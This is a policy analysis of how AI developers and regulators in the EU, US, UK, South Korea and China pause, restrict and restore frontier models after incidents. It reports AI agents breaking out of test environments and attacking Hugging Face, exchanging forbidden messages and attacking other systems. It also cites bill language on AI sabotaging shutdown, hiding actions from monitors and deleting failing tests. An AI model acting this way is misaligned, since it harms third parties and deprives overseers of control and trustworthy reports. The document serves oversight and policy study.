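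OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters in late September. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the model's predecessor its most aligned to date, so a good result for one version may not carry over to the next. No pass mark for release is publicly known. According to Grande (2026), the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited their companies' voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models when they called for tighter rules on 30 November.

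### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside testing company's environment had an internet connection that should have been closed, and Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, notes that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test in which it had internet access by design.

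Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal cyber tests too. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. By 31 August, both kinds of cyber testing had resumed, along with most reinforcement learning. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending an improved classifier.

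Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the new conditions for testing. A classifier blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must by default use a sealed sandbox, which they check before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirm that each task can be solved. Confirming this is directly relevant to the Hugging Face attack, where unsolved tasks led to much of the agents' misconduct.

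Anthropic based its decision to resume on a search of recent internal test transcripts. The search found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find faulty settings that models had used, which Anthropic was still correcting. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* noted that the company's own review was unfinished and that an independent review by METR was only planned. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

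Anthropic had set a clearer restart condition before these incidents. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, because faulty ones were arriving faster than staff could fix them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments and required each repaired one to be recertified before it returned to training. The rule still depended on reviewers' judgement, and Anthropic later found that they had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings as false alarms.

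Anthropic also tested its theory of the cause by training a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports keeping faulty environments out of training, although Anthropic does not claim that they were the only cause of the incidents.

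On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that he said no safety incident had caused. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company put off its next flagship model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security, so the company both sets the standard and judges whether it has been met.

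The developer made every decision in the table.

| Pause | What it limited | Published evidence for restarting | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | Internal access | Replay of a few past failures, without counts | None known |
| OpenAI, early July | Cybersecurity tests | None at the time | None known; failed by 8 July |
| OpenAI, July to 28 August | Code-running research, then reinforcement learning and the largest run | New controls; tests of Astra's behaviour | METR and Redwood studied the attack, not the restart |
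| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and internal use of top models | Summary of break-out tests, three weeks after the restart | Fixes to flaws from an earlier review unverified |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Not applicable; release shelved | None known |
| Anthropic, July and August | Cyber tests and high-risk training environments | New controls; search of test transcripts | METR review only planned |
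| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of next flagship model | Not yet due | None announced for the restart |

### Whether developers should decide alone

The best argument for letting developers decide is speed. OpenAI began stopping its tests on the day of the alert, and its staff now have half an hour to clear a serious one. No regulator could learn of a problem inside a company's network and issue an order that quickly. Developers also know their systems in more detail than anyone else. OpenAI could separate the research that was safe to resume from the rest, while the Commerce Department's order in June ended up shutting two models off for everybody.

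Speed matters much more for stopping a system than for restarting it. An attack can spread within minutes, whereas a training run that waits an extra week for an outside review loses only that week. Developers' technical knowledge is a stronger argument for letting them decide when to restart, because an outside reviewer who doesn't understand the systems may approve a bad repair or delay a good one. But OpenAI's own experts didn't understand what the signs in May meant, and they approved the repair that failed in July. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

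Commercial pressure is clear but hard to measure. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative from competitors. In August, Anthropic had argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But both companies accepted costly delays that no law required, and Anthropic postponed its next flagship less than two weeks after listing its shares. It is impossible to determine from the public record how much weight safety carried, since outsiders do not hear about the pauses that a company considered and rejected.

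A developer that decides for itself when to pause and restart can also change the standard it applies. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the framework's highest thresholds. Most of the framework dated from 2023, so there were good reasons to revise it, and the changes OpenAI described were stricter. A company under more financial strain could as easily loosen its rules, and its customers and others on the internet would have no say.

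Both companies have since asked for laws that would take away their control over some of these decisions. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the company wants California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, the stages where its own failures occurred. Outside access to those stages is already possible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, but any of them could refuse the next time.

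## What European and other laws allow a regulator to order

The European Union (EU) has the broadest written powers to make a developer restrict a frontier model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can restrict a model without banning it and can act urgently. But neither the Act nor its procedural rules specify how a restriction ends.

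### From an alert to a restriction

The Act places its strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In the amended Act, which the Commission publishes online, Articles 90 to 93 set out the steps towards a restriction and Article 101 covers fines.

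According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the process may begin with a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, for which the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts. The panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The AI Office can also start the process without an alert.

The Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to check whether the provider is complying. The request must give a deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

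For these evaluations, the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the European Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. This access would probably let evaluators test a model with its safeguards off. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

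Article 93 then lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

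The Commission must complete an evaluation before it can request a mitigation measure, but the article sets no such condition for taking the model off the market. The first item also omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. A provider could therefore object if the Commission ordered it to add a filter before finishing an evaluation, even though the Commission could in theory have the whole model withdrawn at that point. In practice withdrawal would be difficult, because the EU principle of proportionality requires a measure to suit its aim, restrict no more than necessary and impose no burden out of proportion to its benefit.

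The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting the amount, but the sentence that grants the power covers only fines, so it is unclear whether the Commission could penalise a company for each further day it ignores a request.

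### Commitments and rights of defence

In its online answers about the Act, the European Commission calls technical discussions with providers a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases in which those discussions are not enough. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

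Such a commitment may be the most practical way to derate a model under EU law. The provider knows which limits it can implement, and could propose both the level of a limit and a test for ending it. But the Act does not require a commitment to include either. The procedural rules list reasons for reopening a case the Commission has closed, including broken commitments, misleading information and a significant change in the model's risks, but contain no similar list for relaxing a commitment once the danger has fallen.

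Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which governs checks on ordinary products. An authority must explain the grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. It must also give the company at least ten working days to comment beforehand. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. A recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), describes these rights as a safeguard that applies alongside those in the Act itself.

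A fine requires a longer procedure. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider cannot see the Commission's file until it has received those findings. If the Commission restricts a model before sending them, the provider may have to argue for the model's return without knowing all the evidence.

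Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the EU's Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a decision, so the provider would have to ask the court separately for a suspension. Anthropic had far fewer grounds for challenging the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 than a provider would have for challenging a Commission decision.

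### Urgent orders and the Digital Services Act

The procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They allow the European Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission gives the example of keeping a model off the market, so a narrower limit should also be possible.

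The Commission needs at least a *prima facie* finding (an initial one based on the available evidence) that the provider has broken the Act. The US pipeline regulator does not need such a finding. If a developer followed every rule and still released a model that turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93.

A provider could also argue that the Commission gave itself this power improperly. The Act authorises the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, but does not expressly mention interim measures against model providers. The Commission could cite *Camera Care*, a 1980 case in which the Court of Justice found that it had an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases. The court reasoned that without this power the final decision might come too late to be effective. It also required such measures to be temporary and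 limited to what was necessary in the situation.

That requirement would help a provider whose model stayed restricted for months, because the AI Act's procedural rules set no maximum length for a restriction. By contrast, Article 70 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires an interim measure to apply for a specified period, and the Commission can renew it only as far as necessary. The Commission therefore has to decide again at a known date whether to continue the measure, even if the company has not asked it to.

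The DSA's interim measures apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission could use them against a chatbot built into a large social network, such as Grok on X, but not against a model that a developer sells to businesses for use in their software.

In the best example so far, the Commission announced on 22 April 2024 that it intended to suspend a scheme in TikTok Lite, a version of the video app, that rewarded people for watching. It was concerned about addiction, especially among children. TikTok suspended the scheme in the EU two days later, and in August the Commission made TikTok's promise never to bring it back binding. The threat of an interim order can therefore work quickly, but TikTok gave up only a minor feature and never had to prove that a repaired version was safe.

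### Whether "mitigation" could mean reduced capability

The Act does not define mitigation measures, so the Commission could try to require a provider to run a model at reduced capability. It would have a good argument, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and reducing a capability is a natural way to mitigate a risk that comes from it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models also gives examples of mitigations that reduce what customers can get from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or opening access in stages.

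The provider's best argument against a general cut in capability would be that it is disproportionate, because it would affect every legitimate user. The provider could offer a classifier or a ban on one use instead, and the Commission would have to show that this was not enough. The Commission would probably succeed only if its evaluation linked the danger to a specific capability and found that the safeguards around that capability kept failing.

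The Commission could achieve something similar by restricting the market, for example by allowing sales only to vetted companies or only of a version without tools. No EU court has ruled on either approach.

### Models that never reach a customer

Many of the failures in 2026 involved models in training or testing, and the Commission's power over such models is much less certain. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes the recital that excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. The Act's duties apply once the developer places the model on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption means the Act does not cover testing.

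A Commission official has read the Act more broadly. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions, under which a company places a model on the market by supplying it in the course of business. An escaped agent has not been supplied to a customer. Even if a court accepted the official's reading, the Act would apply only after containment had failed.

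The Commission has a stronger case when a company uses an unreleased model for ordinary work, such as writing the code of a commercial product, because that is not solely research. The same recital suggests that purely internal use stays outside the Act only if it isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. The Act might therefore cover a developer whose staff depend on an internal model to run a service it offers to the public.

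Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 1 December 2026 that providers may not continue to develop, market or use their models if a systemic risk is unacceptable, according to Infostart's *Megállapodtak a tagállamok a mobil műholdas szolgáltatásokról szóló rendelet általános megközelítéséről* (2026). Her statement closely resembles a commitment in the Code of Practice, but it goes further than Article 93, which does not mention development. To halt a training run, the Commission would have to treat the halt as a mitigation measure and show that the Act covers the model.

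### AI systems in products and public services

The Act also regulates complete AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. National authorities supervise most of them, under rules like those for unsafe toys or machinery.

For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, Article 20 requires a provider that suspects a breach to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority must act within seven days of receiving the report.

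Under Article 79, if an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it must tell the company to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system within its own country. Other governments and the Commission then normally have three months to object, and if none does, the measure counts as justified. A restriction can therefore come quickly, and the requirement to comply gives the company some idea of what would end it.

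Most of this has yet to take effect. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Article 73 took effect in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems and will probably matter little before those dates. Until then, a national authority that wanted to restrict a faulty recruitment tool under the Act would have few duties to enforce.

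The same amendments contain the nearest thing in the Act to a restoration standard. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. William Fry explains that a general image tool falls under the ban if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the tool lacks adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it. A provider can make its tool lawful again by repairing the safeguards, without removing the ability to make images. According to the recitals, measures should reflect the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce such output. The recitals do not give an acceptable failure rate.

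National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). If the ban had applied in January, European authorities could have judged Grok by a written test, unlike the Asian governments that blocked it.

### How the Commission has used its powers

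The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Models already on the market before August 2025 are exempt from those powers until August 2027 (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*). The exemption matters little for frontier models because developers replace them quickly.

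After the Hugging Face attack, the Commission took a firmer tone. On 11 September, a spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Ten days later, Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts were questioning how far those powers extend.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. Constantin, citing that report, writes that both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the office considered insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

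On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that information requests always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. She evidently meant that a more formal stage could still follow, although the press had been describing an investigation since October.

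By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any order restricting a general-purpose model, or any mitigation or interim measure against a provider. That is slow compared with the pipeline regulator, which restricted Keystone within a day. In the Commission's defence, the developers had already stopped much of the work concerned, and its legal power over the many unreleased models was in doubt. A hasty order that a court then annulled could have weakened the Commission's position for years.

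The Commission's enforcement of the DSA also suggests that formal decisions will be slow. Since 2023 it has opened more than a dozen cases against platforms and reached preliminary findings 20 times, but it has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Some cases have run for years. The Commission says its decisions must withstand court challenges and that it wants improvements more than penalties. In late 2026 it closed one case against Meta after the company made concessions, and it may well prefer to end a dispute over an AI model the same way.

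### The United Kingdom, South Korea and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is better suited to operating restrictions than anything in the EU's rules for models. The government authorises each type of self-driving vehicle for particular locations and circumstances. The vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the official safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. These requirements continue after the vehicle goes on sale, and a company must remain responsible for how it drives.

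If a vehicle stops meeting the requirements, ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. They could, for example, ban it from motorways but still allow it on city streets. They must normally give notice and consider the company's response, but can move faster in an urgent case. The company can regain its permission by showing that the vehicle again meets the original test of safety in those places. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so there is no record of restrictions under it yet.

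The UK has no comparable law for frontier models. The AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, works by agreement with developers and cannot order them to change or withdraw anything. Other British regulators can act only within their own fields, so neither the data protection regulator nor Ofcom, the communications regulator, could restrict a model simply because it had helped someone attack a power grid. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data and, in urgent cases, give it as little as 24 hours to comply. If circumstances change, the company can apply to have the order cancelled. Ofcom can ask a court to restrict access to an online service that breaks online safety law.

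In an emergency, UK ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations against a threat of serious damage if existing law is inadequate. These regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them. They might be enough to make a company in the UK switch off a model. But the government did not use this power even in the Covid-19 pandemic, and the regulations would be hard to enforce against a developer whose computers and staff are in the United States.

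South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. If the science ministry investigates a company and finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it. This power could justify a partial limit, although the order applies to the violation rather than to danger as such. The Act contains no detailed procedure for ending an order, but in practice the order presumably lapses once the company has corrected the violation. The fine for ignoring an order is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), which a large developer would fear less than bad publicity. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

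China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can order it to make corrections by a deadline, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The rules do not describe how a suspended service gets permission to resume. A 2023 draft would have given providers three months to retrain a model so that it could not repeat the output, but the final version dropped that deadline, perhaps because nobody could promise such a result. The measures also exclude models not offered to the public, so they leave a gap for training and internal use, as EU law does.

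| Law | Limit short of a ban | Urgent action | How the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Yes: mitigation or restricted sales | Yes, but mitigation needs an evaluation first | No rule; commitments can settle the matter |
| EU AI Act, interim measures | Probably | Yes, on signs of a breach | No set length or test |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Yes, by national authorities | Usually after a deadline for correction | Compliance with the Act |
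| EU Digital Services Act, Article 70 | Yes, for very large platforms | Yes, on signs of a breach | On a set date, unless renewed |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Yes: places and circumstances | Yes | Vehicle meets the safety test again |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes: order to correct a violation | After an investigation | Presumably when corrected |
| China, generative AI measures | Yes: order to correct | Suspension in serious cases | No procedure for return |

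### A serious incident in the EU, step by step

Suppose that an AI agent cuts off the electricity in part of a European city on a Monday. The agent runs on a frontier model released in 2026, whose provider has signed the Code of Practice. The code gives the provider two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so the AI Office should have a first report by Wednesday, though it may well have heard about the outage on Monday.

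The Commission could restrict a model most quickly through an interim measure. It would need early evidence of a breach, for instance that the provider never assessed whether its model could attack industrial equipment. It could issue a decision by the end of the week and hear the company afterwards. The decision might bar the model from working as an agent with access to outside systems but leave ordinary chat available. If the provider seemed to have met its obligations, the Commission could instead request a market restriction under Article 93, again citing urgency. A mitigation measure would take longer because the AI Office would first have to consult the AI Board, obtain access and complete its tests.

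The limit would apply only to the EU market, so an agent running for a customer outside the EU could still reach a European power grid over the internet. The provider might prevent this by applying the limit worldwide, as Anthropic did in June for a different reason, but the Commission probably could not force it to.

To have the limit lifted, the provider would first use its right to a hearing and a prompt review. It could then offer commitments, such as adding a classifier that blocks commands to industrial equipment and letting the Commission's evaluators repeat the attack many times with the same access as the provider's engineers. If the results satisfied the Commission, it could make the commitments binding and withdraw the interim measure. The law does not specify how many successful attacks would be too many, or how soon the Commission must answer. The provider could ask the EU's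 General Court to annul the decision within two months of receiving it, but such cases often take more than a year, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

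## What United States law allows and what the 2026 bills would add

Apart from the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June, no federal law gives a regulator clear power to restrict a frontier model because it is dangerous. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can restrict some AI products indirectly. In the second half of 2026, Congress considered bills that would create a direct power to restrict dangerous models. The two leading bills treat the restoration of a restricted model very differently.

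### What federal officials can do now

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The agency can bring a case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. Most companies settle and accept a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years and carries a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation.

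One of these settlements comes close to an operating restriction on AI. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance in its shops for five years. The FTC had alleged that its system wrongly matched thousands of customers to suspected shoplifters. The trigger, the limit and its length were clear, but Rite Aid would not have needed approval to resume using the technology after five years. It would have had to test any new system itself, and stop using it if it could not control the risks. The chain closed its last shops in 2025, before the ban ended.

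The FTC would find it harder to restrict a frontier model. It could argue that a developer whose agents break into other companies' computers has security so poor that it is unfair, as it has argued against companies that lost customers' data. But in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order demanded reasonable data security without specifying what the company had to do. An order to make a model reasonably safe would probably fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to specify the conduct it was prohibiting, such as giving agents internet access during training, and it could do that only after someone had worked out what went wrong.

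The FTC has recently put more effort into limiting state regulation. On 1 July 2026 it voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to do this.

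The White House has mostly relied on voluntary measures, such as the June executive order on sharing models before release. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. The FTC might still act against a company that broke the accord, since a broken public promise can count as deception if it misled customers.

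In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. That month the Force demanded that developers report incidents and remedy them, but stated no penalty for refusing. It has no known power like that of the California DMV, which could have suspended Cruise's permits when it asked the company to halve its fleet. A developer might well comply anyway, with the June order in mind.

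### The state frontier laws

California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let any official suspend or limit a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

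New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, went through a similar change. The legislature first voted to prohibit the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that prohibition and kept publication duties, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines.

Illinois passed SB 315 shortly before the June draft of a federal law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the later federal bill groups the Illinois law with California's and New York's as statutes on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. None of those subjects includes a power to stop a model. State attorneys general could also sue under general consumer protection law, which allows injunctions, but would face much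 the same difficulties as the FTC.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office published a supporter's argument that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. The bill would require these companies to keep that ability and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

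The sponsor's 13 July draft of the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train, at US cloud prices, and that the operator offers to others. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exclude a developer's newest model, which earned nothing the year before. The department could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

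A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

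The last kind has no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deleted a failing test to make its results look better would arguably qualify, so the department could receive very many reports.

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident has occurred and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The pipeline regulator, by contrast, can also act on a hazard that has not yet caused an accident.

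The draft lets the Secretary order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, such as stopping the model from answering, ending user access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, or shutting the system down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) describes this as a power to order a slowdown or shutdown, but the word "slowdown" does not appear in the draft. Reducing a model's speed or computing is in a separate list of graduated measures that the department must consider when it writes its rules, along with disabling one capability and going back to an earlier version. The list's title, "graduated deployment-corrections framework", echoes the 2023 paper by O'Brien and colleagues.

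The Secretary could probably order a company to halve the computing power a model uses, since the four listed actions are only examples. But a company might not have built the means to do this unless the department's rules had required it. A shutdown would then be easier to carry out, even where a partial limit would have been enough.

Compliance would be fairly easy to check. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify this through an audit, records, an inspection or other forensic review. The fine for disobeying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, against $2 million a day for other violations. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so obeying the order might still cost it more than the higher fine, although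 the government could also sue.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on an order and has no clause on restoration. A company has 48 hours after the order to ask the department to reconsider, and the request is denied if the department does not respond within five days. A developer is unlikely to find the cause of a serious failure in 48 hours, let alone repair it. The company may also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The department could lift the order on its own initiative, but the bill gives a developer no right to have evidence of a sound repair considered.

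### The Hugging Face attack as a test

Broadband Breakfast points out two provisions that may leave the July attack on Hugging Face outside the bill. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents began the attack during a cybersecurity test. It also covers only systems offered to others, and OpenAI had not released the model it was testing.

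The department and OpenAI could dispute whether the first exclusion applies. The draft defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as testing "in a controlled environment". The department could argue that the agents left that environment when they reached another company's servers. OpenAI could answer that ExploitGym was still "other structured testing", which the draft does not define. A court might accept either reading.

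The second exclusion is open to challenge because the definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of its computing. The requirement to offer the technology to others appears in the definition of a covered company. The department could argue that OpenAI's public products make it a covered company, and that an expensive research model it also runs is therefore covered too. However, the definition of a covered company ties both the offer and the revenue to "such technology", which suggests that it refers to the same system throughout.

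The bill might apply more clearly to the earlier warning signs than to the attack. The agents had been exchanging forbidden messages during training since May, and training may not count as testing. If what an internal team saw late that month counted as awareness of a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the department by mid-June, about three weeks before the tests resumed and failed. But the team did not understand what it had seen, so it might not have thought there was anything to report.

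The draft's date suggests that it was not written with this attack in mind, because OpenAI's investigators did not link their agents to the attack until 20 July. A short amendment could fix the problem by ending the exemption when a system leaves the test environment or affects anyone outside it. Without some exemption, companies would have to report every test that succeeded in making a model misbehave, and might run fewer such tests.

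### The FRONTIER Act

The same day Lieu introduced his bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Most of the bill concerns transparency and outside audits, but Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Section 8 would therefore cover the research models that EU law may not.

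The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon in a way that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is present or impending, even if no incident has happened yet, and tests are not exempt.

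Even so, the standard is hard to meet. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Secretary could have argued that agents able to break into one company unprompted might soon do $1 billion of damage to another, but OpenAI could have replied that no damage on that scale was impending once it had stopped the tests.

An order can limit particular users, purposes or means of access, and can make permission depend on specified safeguards. The Secretary could, for example, let a model run only without internet access or only with a fixed amount of computing per task. The bill does not mention capability levels, but its wording seems broad enough to allow a limit based on them.

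The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, but the Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision, or after 45 days at the latest, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on written findings. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but every renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

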